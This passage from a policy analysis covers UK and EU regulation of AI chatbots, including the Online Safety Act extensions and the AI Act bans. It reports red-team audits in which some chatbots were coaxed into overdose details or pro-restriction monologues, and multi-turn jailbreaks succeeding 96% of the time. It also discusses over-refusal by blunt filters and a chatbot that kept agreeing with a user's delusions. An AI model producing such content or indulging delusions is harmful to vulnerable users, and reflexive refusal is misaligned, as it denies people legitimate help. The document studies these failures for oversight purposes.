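| Meta AI, app | Not given | 5% |

Claude's app also refused reliably. A newer Gemini release did no better than the one in the table. Gemini's app completed a case file on a fictional 14-year-old's overdose, including the amount she took, in two of six attempts. ChatGPT's API twice produced a monologue justifying severe food restriction, which is close to what the girl who skips meals might want.

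The results for ChatGPT show how hard it is to know what a test has measured. The app did better than the API, but the two ran different models, so Steel and colleagues could not tell whether the app's extra safeguards or the change of model made the difference. They also reached the APIs through an intermediary company, which may have affected the answers. They cite Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who found that one model behaved very differently through its API than through its chat interface. A regulator that wants to know what the public receives therefore has to test the app.

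The samples are small. Claude Haiku failed once in about 60 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% under the same attacks. That is still far below 62%, so the ranking at the extremes is solid, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The attacks also imitate a determined user who knows how to get round a refusal, unlike most distressed teenagers. The audit is therefore better evidence of how much pressure a system can withstand than of how often it harms children.

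Long conversations matter because a model that does well on single questions can do badly on a series of them. Steel and colleagues cite Rahman and colleagues (2025), whose multi-turn attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a model people had considered almost immune to single-question attacks.

The audit did not measure how often the four chatbots refuse harmless requests. Steel and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that competition corrects excessive caution, since users leave a chatbot that refuses too much, whereas nobody but the user may ever learn of a harmful answer. That is plausible for homework and recipes but less convincing for a nurse or a worried father who asks about self-harm, because such questions are too rare to affect a company's sales. Meta AI did well because a filter stopped the conversation before the model could answer. Steel and colleagues call this method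 blunt, so Meta AI's low score may partly reflect over-refusal.

### What red teaming can and can't measure

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Testers choose a harm, devise ways to draw it out, record what works and pass the results to engineers, who add safeguards such as filters and repeat the attacks. Ofcom's discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) sets out the stages and limitations of red teaming and the steps that firms can take. In its summary, Ofcom noted that many major developers claimed to do some red teaming, but that people did not agree on how to do it, what skills it takes or what should happen afterwards.

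Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, raised similar doubts and asked what role, if any, red-teaming could play in regulation. If a company can choose its own testers, targets and definition of success, a regulator learns very little from its statement that it has "red-teamed" a model. The McGill audit partly addresses this problem because it used the same attacker, judge and threshold for every company.

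A red team looks for the worst answers it can get from a model. One success proves that a weakness exists, but the share of attacks that succeed depends on the attackers' skill, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers. For that, testers need requests that resemble ordinary use. A regulator needs both kinds of test, because a weakness that only an expert can find now may soon be posted on a public forum.

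A legal standard that allowed no failures would be unworkable. Steel and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues (2024) that a long enough hostile prompt can draw out any behaviour that alignment training has left possible. A regulator could instead set a maximum failure rate for each kind of harm, with a much lower limit for overdose instructions than for tips on getting drunk. It could also compare how different companies' models respond to the same attacks. If one company's chatbot fails in 5% of conversations and another's in 67%, the second company will struggle to argue that nothing better was technically possible.

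### What audits and company data could add

Outsiders can measure how a model responds to their own requests, but only the company knows how often users send similar ones. In the earlier example, a million requests for dangerous advice would produce about 3,000 harmful answers if 1% of them were disguised and about 11,000 if 5% were. Auditors and vetted researchers could ask for the actual percentage under the DSA.

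An auditor could also compare the company's test results for successive versions, including any version it released despite a bad result, and repeat a sample of the tests. The repeat tests should use ordinary accounts that the company can't identify as the auditor's, so that the auditor gets the same model and filters as other users. In *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate called for risk assessments that independent experts can audit, access for researchers, and regular figures on how safeguards perform in real use.

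Some parts of a company's system are easier to check than its model. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center's researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's form for EU users. Only one of the 20 reports got a response. A regulator could interpret that result without statistics, but it's doubtful whether the DSA's reporting rules cover answers the model itself wrote.

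### When the test itself is a crime

Steel and colleagues left child sexual abuse material out of their audit because of its legal status. UK law bans such images, including computer-generated ones, with no general exception for safety tests, so a tester who generates one with an image model may have committed an offence. Companies and charities have therefore had good reason not to test for one of the most harmful kinds of image a model can produce.

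In November 2025 the UK government proposed a defence for authorised testers. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence would let them test AI models for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as child abuse material. The defence is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

The defence in section 111 covers people authorised by the Secretary of State to test whether a technology can create prohibited material, or to investigate whether somebody made or adapted it for that purpose. The Secretary of State can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and can make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply, which include making indecent images of children and creating fake intimate images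 of adults, but no terrorism offences. Someone who tests whether a model will write a bomb-making manual therefore has to rely on any defences in terrorism law.

Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026. They let the Secretary of State create the defence through regulations. A tester is protected only once those regulations are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester under them. Section 111 does not require a company to apply.

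Ofcom has a separate route under section 72 of the same Act, which will make it a crime to possess a tool made for generating child abuse images but gives a defence to Ofcom's staff and people who assist them. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* compares this defence to existing ones in the Protection of Children Act 1978, so Ofcom can probably examine an image model itself or hire a specialist. But the section 72 defence covers only work done for Ofcom's online safety functions, and it is uncertain whether those include testing a standalone image generator that the OSA does not regulate.

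Testers without authorisation have to rely on indirect evidence. A developer can use hash matching on its training images, and it can switch off image generation and check whether the input filter rejects illegal requests. It can also test separately whether the model will draw naked adults and whether it will draw children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. These checks can reveal an obvious danger, but they can't show how often the finished product would generate an illegal image.

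## How does the UK propose to bring all chatbots under the Act?

In April 2026 the UK Parliament gave ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to any online service that generates content with AI. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use that power. It covers illegal content and serious crime but not lawful material that harms children, so ministers could not use it to stop a standalone chatbot from telling a fifteen-year-old how to hide skipped meals. They have a separate power over children's use of online services, which might cover such a case. The House of Lords wanted to go further and make it a crime to supply a dangerous chatbot.

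### The power to amend the Act

On 16 February 2026, after the Grok images, the government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the OSA's illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which followed in April, adds section 216A to the OSA. The new section lets the Secretary of State amend the OSA by regulations to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from "illegal AI-generated content". It also allows amendments to reduce the risk of harm when people use AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, the serious crimes that the OSA lists, such as terrorism and fraud.

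An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if it rarely does, and whether or not it searches the web or has a share button. Section 216A also removes the rule that illegal content on a user-to-user service must be user-generated, so if Amir designs a character and Beth chats with it alone, nobody would have to decide which of them generated the replies.

The regulations can give AI services the duties on illegal content that social networks and search engines already have, or similar ones. Providers would then have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and handle reports and complaints. The regulations can also make them act against fraudulent adverts and report child abuse images that their own models generate. Some duties that social networks have only for priority offences could apply to AI services for all illegal content, which would be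 stricter than the present law.

Ministers can require Ofcom to include AI services in its register of risks, and can let it demand information from providers, write codes of practice and impose fines.

Ministers can exempt some kinds of AI service and set thresholds for others. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) presents this as a way to keep the rules "targeted and proportionate". Exempting a shop's help bot would be sensible. A threshold based on size would be riskier, since some of the most harmful services, such as nudification sites, can be small.

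The duties that ministers can extend do not include section 12 of the OSA, which protects children from lawful but harmful material. The table shows how this power would apply to several cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Could regulations under section 216A cover it? |
|---|---|
| A standalone image generator makes a sexual image of a child | Yes |
| A standalone chatbot drafts a scam message for a fraudster | Yes, as help with a priority offence |
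| An agent emails a fake nude of a woman to her employer | Probably, as use of an AI service to commit a priority offence |
| A standalone chatbot praises a suicidal man's plan | Only if the regulations change the test of intention |
| A standalone chatbot tells a girl how to hide skipped meals | No, because the advice is lawful |
| A chatbot agrees with a man's delusions for three weeks | No, for the same reason |
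| A man runs an open-weight model on his own laptop | No, because it is not an internet service |

In the suicide case, the reply is probably not illegal under the intention test in section 192(7) of the OSA. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked ministers to promise that the regulations would remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content, according to Parallel Parliament. Section 216A does not require this change but seems to allow it, because regulations may amend any provision of the OSA that mentions a bot or an automated tool.

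Ministers could, for example, require a provider to ask whether the same words would be illegal if a human stranger had sent them in the same conversation. That test would cover the reply to the suicidal man but not dialogue a chatbot wrote for a novel. A company might object that the power exists only to deal with illegal content, so ministers cannot use it to make lawful content illegal. Ministers could answer that Parliament also let them amend any definition in the OSA. Their legal position would be stronger if they changed only what a provider must treat as illegal for its safety duties and did not change the criminal law.

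### The December consultation

Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers have already decided to bring all chatbots under the Act and want views on how to do it. They propose a new category of AI services that Ofcom would regulate. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to lay regulations before Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

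The consultation asks which services the rules should cover and what providers should have to do. Besides chatbots, it includes image, video and audio generators and "tools that act on a user's behalf" (agents). The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds companion chatbots and code generators to this list, and mentions targeted exemptions.

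Exemptions will be difficult. For example, a fraudster could use a code generator to copy a bank's website, but nearly all requests for code are harmless, and a real bank might request the same login page. The new power could give suppliers of agents a clear duty, which they currently lack under the OSA, to prevent crimes that don't involve posting or searching. These crimes can also be hard to recognise, because an agent may carry out a fraud as a series of ordinary steps, such as looking up an address and sending an email, and a supplier that checks each step separately could miss it.

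Providers would have the OSA's usual basic duties to assess and reduce risk, and Ofcom could fine them up to the Act's usual maximum. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, said that no parent should be left guessing what a chatbot tells their child in private. The proposals would give parents much less reassurance than that, because many of the harmful things a chatbot might say to a child are legal.

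The new category could also remove protection that children already have. A chatbot that searches the web is a search service today, so its provider must protect children from lawful but harmful search content. Section 216A lets ministers take AI services out of the OSA's existing categories. If they moved ChatGPT into a category with only illegal content duties, children would lose that protection when it answers from a web search. Nothing in the announcement suggests that ministers intend this, but the regulations should state that the new duties add to the existing ones.

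Standalone chatbots are unlikely to have enforceable duties soon. Both Houses must approve the regulations, and Ofcom will probably need to write or adapt codes and guidance. The OSA's illegal content duties took effect 17 months after Parliament passed the Act. If Parliament approved the regulations in July 2027, for example, a similar interval would end in December 2028, though Ofcom could move faster because it already has codes to adapt.

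### A crime to supply an unsafe chatbot

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded the children's charity 5Rights, thought the government's power was too weak. On 18 March 2026 she asked the Lords to create new criminal offences instead, and they agreed. Parallel Parliament gives the text of her amendment on terrorism and violence, which contains three offences:

1. Creating or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content, including language that promotes terrorism or real-world violence.
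2. Creating or supplying a chatbot without assessing the risk that it will produce such content.
3. Identifying such a risk and failing to take steps against it before releasing the chatbot to the public.

The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. For users under 18, the amendments also covered content that the OSA treats as harmful to children, including instructions for suicide and encouragement of eating disorders, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). They would therefore have covered the advice on skipped meals. Another amendment in the group would have banned features that keep children hooked, such as making users feel guilty for ending a conversation. It would also have required bots to direct users to help when asked about suicide or self-harm.

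Kidron argued that a parent whose child is in trouble with a chatbot has nowhere to go for help. The police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue, and Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints. Officials had also told her they could not guarantee that the final regulations would cover generative AI or search. MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) reports that 31 organisations and individuals backed her proposal.

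The second and third offences in her amendment are better than the first. They would punish a company for failing to test its product or ignoring a known danger, both of which it can avoid. The first would punish a company if its chatbot produced prohibited content, however rarely. Any capable model will occasionally do so if enough people try to make it, so almost every chatbot supplier would risk prosecution. The wording might also cover a villain's speech that a chatbot wrote for a thriller. Yet the amendment defined a chatbot as a system designed to respond like a human or hold human-like conversations, so an image generator with a plain text box might not have been covered.

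Lord Davies asked who at a company would be guilty, from the engineer to the investors. This is also hardest to answer for the first offence, whereas a duty to carry out a risk assessment could fall on a named executive.

### Did the offence become law?

Law firms disagree about whether Parliament enacted the offence. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* both describe it as part of that Act, but RPC was still treating it as a proposal in June, six weeks after the bill became law.

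The chatbot offences, however, were among the amendments that came from outside the government, according to a briefing by the House of Commons Library (2026), and ministers opposed them when the bill returned to the Commons in April. Two days later, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments. The government instead offered a progress report by the end of the year, which she called "process not action". Lord Hanson replied for the government that both sides wanted to protect children and disagreed only about what would work in practice (Parallel Parliament).

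The final Act contains the government's alternative. Section 249, directly after the new power, required ministers to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they had already laid draft regulations. There is no chatbot offence next to it, and Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) includes none in its detailed list of the Act's online safety provisions. The offence therefore almost certainly did not become law, and the other two firms may have been describing the version of the bill that the Lords had passed.

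### Should ministers be able to rewrite the Act?

Lawyers call a power to amend an Act of Parliament by regulations a "Henry VIII power", after the king who claimed the right to legislate by proclamation. Lord Davies, speaking for the Conservatives, called section 216A "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers" and warned that a future government could use it to remove all rules on AI. Lord Russell, who had served on the committee that examines regulations, said that much of what it saw was poor quality and lacked a proper explanation or impact assessment.

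The government defends the power mainly on grounds of speed. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) states that regulations would let ministers consult on new risks and then act quickly. The memorandum adds that they would not have to wait for another suitable bill. It also describes the power as constrained, because ministers can use it only for its two purposes and need the approval of both Houses.

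Those limits resolve part of Davies's objection. Regulations that simply abolished protections would be hard to defend as a way of reducing harm from illegal content, and a court could strike them down. Kidron's complaint that Parliament would have no oversight was also too strong, since either House can reject the regulations. But neither House can normally amend them, so peers who wanted one more safeguard would have to accept the rules without it or have none. The argument about speed is also weaker now, because ministers took more than seven months after the Act became law to open the consultation.

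Clement-Jones offered to consider supporting the power if ministers agreed to a "super-affirmative" procedure for major decisions, in which Parliament comments on a draft before ministers produce the final version. That would add some months, but it would suit rules that bind a whole industry. The Act requires only the ordinary approval procedure, though ministers could still publish draft regulations for committees to examine.

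He also wanted providers to give Ofcom their technical designs, so that nobody could hide behind a complicated supply chain. Section 216A lets ministers extend Ofcom's powers to demand information, but only to providers of AI services. A developer that rents out its model over the internet probably provides such a service. A developer that only publishes its model's parameters for download probably doesn't, so Ofcom might have to ask the company whose app uses the model for information that only the developer has.

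### Would the copied duties work?

If ministers copied the OSA's existing duties word for word, they would also copy the wording on how quickly content spreads, which fits chatbots' private replies badly. Some ministers still describe chatbots in the language of social media. According to Parallel Parliament, Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the Commons that services such as Grok would have to "proactively remove" illegal intimate images. Removal does little about a private image the user has already seen.

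In its memorandum, the government accepts that chatbots work differently and need "more tailored duties", and under section 216A the new duties only have to be similar to the old ones. The problem is therefore how to draft the regulations. They could, for instance, focus on how often a model produces illegal content instead of how far that content spreads.

Carefully drafted regulations would also partly meet Graham Smith's demand for clarity about what a company has to detect and block. They could name the kinds of offence to test for and require companies to measure how often their chatbots wrongly refuse requests.

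There is also some doubt about how well the original duties work. In November 2026, the chair of a Lords inquiry into the OSA cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Nine months is a short time, and section 216A does not extend the children's duties, but the finding is still a reason for ministers to check whether the new rules change what models produce, not just whether companies have completed the paperwork.

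### Separate measures for children

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers a different power, in a new section 214A of the OSA. Winston Taylor's lawyers explain that ministers can require online services to keep children out or to restrict particular features. Regulations could limit how long children use a service each day, or the hours when they can use it. The purpose is to protect children from harm, including harm from content, whether or not it is illegal.

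The first regulations are due within about 15 months of the Act, or 21 at the latest, so between summer 2027 and early 2028. Ministers may extend them to chatbots. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* that in June 2026 the government was expected to include chatbots in its restrictions for under-16s. The News International reports that the planned rules would ban sexual conversations between chatbots and minors, and require breaks for users under 18.

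The ban on sexual chat would fill a gap, since the OSA's special pornography rules do not cover text. It would need a clear boundary, so that a fourteen-year-old could still ask about contraception or report abuse. Compulsory breaks could help a child who talks to a companion bot late into the night, or give her a chance to speak to somebody else. But they would do little to prevent a single dangerous answer, which can come within the first half-hour, as one did in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of ChatGPT.

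Both measures depend on the company knowing who is a child. If it has to check everyone's age, adults may have to identify themselves to a service they also tell about their health problems or debts. Companies could reduce that risk by using an outside company to check ages and report only whether each user is over 18.

Ministers have two powers that could help the girl who skips meals, but both are incomplete. Section 216A lets them regulate what a chatbot produces, but only if the content is illegal or helps somebody commit a priority offence. Section 214A covers lawful harm to children, but mainly by restricting their access. Ministers could perhaps use that power to improve safety by barring children from any chatbot that lacks a tested under-18 mode. It would be simpler for Parliament to extend the OSA's existing child-protection duties to AI services.

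### The ban on nudification tools

Parliament dealt with nudification tools directly in section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. Under section 250, a company is also guilty of an offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their authority. This rule may not help against a company whose managers do everything abroad.

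Unlike the OSA's age-check duty, the offence applies to the tool itself, so a nudification site cannot comply by admitting only adults. Jones told the Commons that the new offence and the power over AI services would deliver "an effective ban on nudification tools". Section 99 is aimed at tools for making such images, so it may not cover a general image model that can also undress people. Ministers have not yet made regulations under section 216A, the power over AI services, and until they do, the illegal content duties will not cover a standalone general-purpose image generator.

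The government also rejected a proposal from the Lords to make possession of a nudification tool a crime, because Jones thought it would add little. Keeping a nudification model on a laptop is therefore not an offence under section 99, though using it to make a fake nude of a colleague without her consent is a crime. The law is stricter on tools for making child abuse images, because section 72 will also make possessing such a tool an offence. A possession offence for nudification tools would let the police act when they find a tool but no pictures. It would also have to distinguish these tools from ordinary image models with innocent uses, which is easier when somebody has advertised the tool for undressing people.

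### Lawful harm to adults and the product approach

Neither new power would help the man whose chatbot encouraged his delusions about the neighbours, because he is an adult and the chatbot's replies are lawful. Parliament has been reluctant to regulate such material. The bill that became the OSA originally included duties on lawful content harmful to adults, but the government dropped them in 2022 after critics argued that companies would remove legitimate speech.

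One alternative is to regulate a chatbot as a product. Compliance would then depend on whether the company designed and tested it with reasonable care, not on whether any particular sentence was illegal. In the Lords debate, Clement-Jones pointed to American families who argue in lawsuits that badly safeguarded chatbots are defective products. Kidron's proposed duty to assess risks before release and ban on manipulative features followed similar reasoning.

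This approach suits the man's case better than content rules do. A company could test whether its model keeps agreeing with a user who shows signs of psychosis, and whether its safeguards weaken in longer conversations. It could also have the model suggest outside help, or stop a companion character from pleading with the user to stay, and a regulator would not need to list forbidden opinions for any of these steps.

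The free-speech objection still applies to a product rule, because a chatbot's design affects what it says. A company that feared liability for every distressed user might train its model to avoid religion, politics and illness. The rule should therefore focus on features and patterns that a company can test, and count refusals of ordinary questions as a fault. It would also need a realistic standard, since even a careful company will sometimes fail to recognise a person in crisis.

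Existing British product law is a poor substitute. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for injuries from defective products, but it defines products as goods or electricity, so it may not cover an online chatbot. It also provides compensation after an injury and does not require anyone to test a model beforehand. A general safety duty for adults would take a new Act of Parliament. Ministers could not create one under section 216A, because most of the harm it would address involves no illegal content and no priority offence.

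## Does the EU's AI Act cover what the Digital Services Act leaves out?

The AI Act covers only part of what the Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves out. The DSA regulates services that carry, store or find information, so a standalone chatbot is mostly outside it. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates the technology itself. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot app.

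The AI Act therefore covers every chatbot on the EU market, but that alone brings few duties. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as border control, and requires disclosure that some other systems are AI. Companies can sell all other systems without meeting any requirements under the Act. The European Commission (2025) notes that these made up an estimated 85% of AI systems at the time of the original proposal, which was before ChatGPT's release.

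One term has a different meaning in the AI Act. There, a "provider" is the company that offers a chatbot under its own name, and a "deployer" is somebody who uses an AI system at work.

### Labels on generated content

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains what it requires. Providers must make sure people know from the start of the first conversation that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark in the images, sound, video and text their systems generate. People who use AI at work must visibly label deepfakes, as well as text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review. A private person who posts a deepfake has no such duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

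The marks also help with the DSA. According to *Recital 120*, an explanatory paragraph of the AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they are particularly relevant to the largest platforms, which have to find and reduce risks from the spread of AI-made content. But Article 50 deals only with deception. A fifteen-year-old who asks a chatbot how to hide skipped meals usually knows that it is a chatbot, and Article 50 does not restrict the answer.

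### Duties on the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In a 2025 statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of a code of practice for these duties gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model.

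The code is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers who follow the code must always assess: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is too high, they must reduce it and assess it again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that these developers must also look for other risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

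A model that encouraged self-harm in many conversations might count as a risk to public health. However, the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Since a small, old model can also encourage self-harm, a developer could argue that this danger is not systemic under the Act. The code also doesn't cover companies that build apps on other people's models. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models "and not AI systems".

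### Manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 bans some practices by companies of any size. Article 5(1)(a) covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Either ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

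Parts of this test suit chatbots well. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that significant harm can be physical or psychological, and that cumulative effects count. That could help the man whose chatbot spent three weeks agreeing with his delusions about the neighbours. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, distorting behaviour need not be the system's objective, as long as it is the effect. The provider's intentions therefore matter less than in the OSA's definition of illegal content.

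Exploitation is harder to show when a chatbot simply gave a bad answer. A companion app that uses a child's fear of being alone to keep her talking is a plausible case, but an app that occasionally encourages self-harm because its provider tested it badly is a much weaker one. The Act also does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, though severe depression might count as a disability.

Fines for breaching the AI Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement a year after the bans took effect. It gives August 2025 as the date from which authorities could enforce them, whereas the Commission gives August 2026.

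### What changed in 2026

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concludes that neither of those bans covers a nudification app, because the app does not manipulate its victim into doing anything. The report is the Commission's first annual review of the bans and the high-risk list, for which it consulted a database of 3,791 reported AI incidents.

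The EU has since closed that gap. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025 without a ban on such systems, and the Council and the European Parliament added one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), and the new bans have applied since 2 December.

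The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it, regardless of the child's identity or consent.

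A provider breaks these rules if the system is intended to make such material. It also breaks them if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The law's recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

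This rule comes close to the failure-rate standard a regulator would need for a model. An image generator clearly fails if it produces a fake nude in response to a plain request, but it probably passes if it does so once in 100,000 determined attempts and the company corrects misuse when it finds it. The rule also goes further than the UK's offence of supplying nudification tools, because it covers general-purpose generators with poor safeguards.

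The ban on intimate images doesn't apply to cartoonish pictures or partial nudity that leaves intimate parts covered, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted on X would fall outside it.

| Rule | Applies from | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and exploitation, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Most capable models, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) | No |
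| Disclosure, marking and labelling, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Marking only: systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
| Intimate images and child abuse material, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as border control | 2 December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Delayed by a year |

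### How the two laws fit together

Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves the DSA's liability rules unchanged. A company that tests its model and marks its images does not thereby gain the DSA's liability protection for hosts for what the model writes. A forum can still have that protection when some of its users' posts are AI-generated.

The same product can come under both laws. The European Commission's *Recital 119* gives the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single answer. Such a chatbot may be a search engine under the DSA "to the extent that" it works this way. That wording supports the narrow reading of ChatGPT's designation, which excludes answers written without a search. But the recital also allows for AI systems that are only part of an intermediary service, so it doesn't settle whether those answers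 are covered.

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to save companies from doing the same work twice. When a model is built into a designated platform or search engine, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to it. The company's "corresponding obligations" under the Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 118*).

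The word "corresponding" probably limits the presumption to the assessment and reduction of systemic risks under Article 55. The DSA has no equivalent of the ban on nudification systems, so a DSA assessment can hardly count as compliance with that ban. The presumption should also fail for risks that the DSA doesn't list, such as loss of control over a model. And if a developer uses a model in its search engine and also rents it to companion apps, an assessment of the search engine gives little information about how the model behaves in those apps.

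The 2026 amendments centralise more of the supervision. Under the new Article 75(1), the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the AI Act against providers of AI systems that are, or are built into, a designated platform or search engine. According to a recital, the DSA risk assessment is the "first point of entry" for examining such a system, though the AI Office can still act against breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The same recital says authorities may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, officials who found evidence of a dangerous model during a DSA case might have to request it again to use it under the AI Act.

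### A companion chatbot with two million users

Suppose a companion app has two million users in the EU, no web search and no way to share characters. It sometimes tells users who mention self-harm that it is a good way to cope.

The app is too small for the DSA's strictest duties and counts at most as a host for saved conversations. Article 50 of the AI Act requires its provider to tell users that they are talking to AI and to mark the model's output as AI-generated. Article 55 also places duties on the model's developer, but only if the model is among the most capable, which excludes small open-weight models.

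Article 5's ban applies only if the app manipulates or exploits its users in the sense described above. The Commission accepts in its review that the most harmful self-help chatbots may fall under the ban, and that most of the others fit none of the high-risk uses.

There are two exceptions, and both depend on details that have little to do with the danger. An app that the provider markets as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device, subject to strict controls, while an app marketed for "wellbeing" may not be. An app designed to recognise emotions can be high-risk from December 2027, but only if it uses biometric data, such as a voice or a face. An app that infers despair from a user's voice could therefore need a full risk-management system, while one that infers it from typed messages would not.

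Neither law clearly covers careless encouragement of self-harm. If 1% of the app's 2 million users mentioned self-harm in a month and the app encouraged it in one in 50 of those cases, 400 people a month would receive such a reply. Unless Article 5 of the AI Act applied, neither law would require the provider to find out how many people received these replies or to reduce the number.

### A large model inside a designated search engine

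Google's AI summaries are an example of the arrangement that the two laws cover best. Google has the DSA's full risk and audit duties because it operates a very large search engine. As the model's developer, it also has the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act if the model is capable enough, subject to the presumption in recital 118. It must also comply with Articles 5 and 50 of that Act.

If a girl in Dublin asks how to hide skipped meals and Google's AI summary tells her, Google should already have tested for that kind of answer. But neither law gives her a right to a safe answer to her question, because the duties concern the service as a whole.

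### A small image generator

Since 2 December, it has been illegal to offer a website in the EU that turns photographs into realistic nudes, whatever its size. The ban applies even to a site with 50,000 users, which is far too small for the DSA's top tier and whose model may be too small for Article 55. A general image generator of the same size is legal only if it has adequate safeguards against such pictures.

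Other harmful pictures are much less restricted. If somebody uses the site to make a picture of a teacher drunk in a classroom, the provider has to mark it as AI-made, but neither law requires the provider to refuse the request. A private person who makes and posts the picture doesn't have to label it.

The ban's scope also becomes less certain further along the supply chain. It applies to AI systems, and a hobbyist who uploads only a model file might argue that the file is not yet a system. The recitals mention open-source releases, which suggests that the legislators did not mean to exempt them. It is also unclear whether adding a ready-made file that depicts a particular woman counts as "significant technical modification" of a general model. If it does, the general model's developer has a good defence. The AI Act does not cover a man who runs the result on his own laptop for private purposes,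 though he may be committing a crime under national law.

### Complementary laws or a gap in the middle?

The view that the two laws complement each other is partly official policy. Recital 118 describes the AI Act as adding to the duties of intermediary services, and the Commission's 2026 review names the DSA as an additional safeguard for people who use AI companions. This view is convincing for Google's summaries, where the DSA covers the service and Article 55 of the AI Act covers the model behind it. It is also convincing for fake nudes, because the AI Act's ban stops small suppliers from providing the tools that make them, and the DSA makes platforms deal with the copies that spread.

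The argument is much less convincing for the companion app. The DSA safeguards that the Commission lists are risk duties for the largest services, protection of minors on online platforms, and a ban on manipulative interfaces. A standalone app with two million users is too small for the risk duties, and in most cases it is not an online platform, so the other two safeguards don't apply either.

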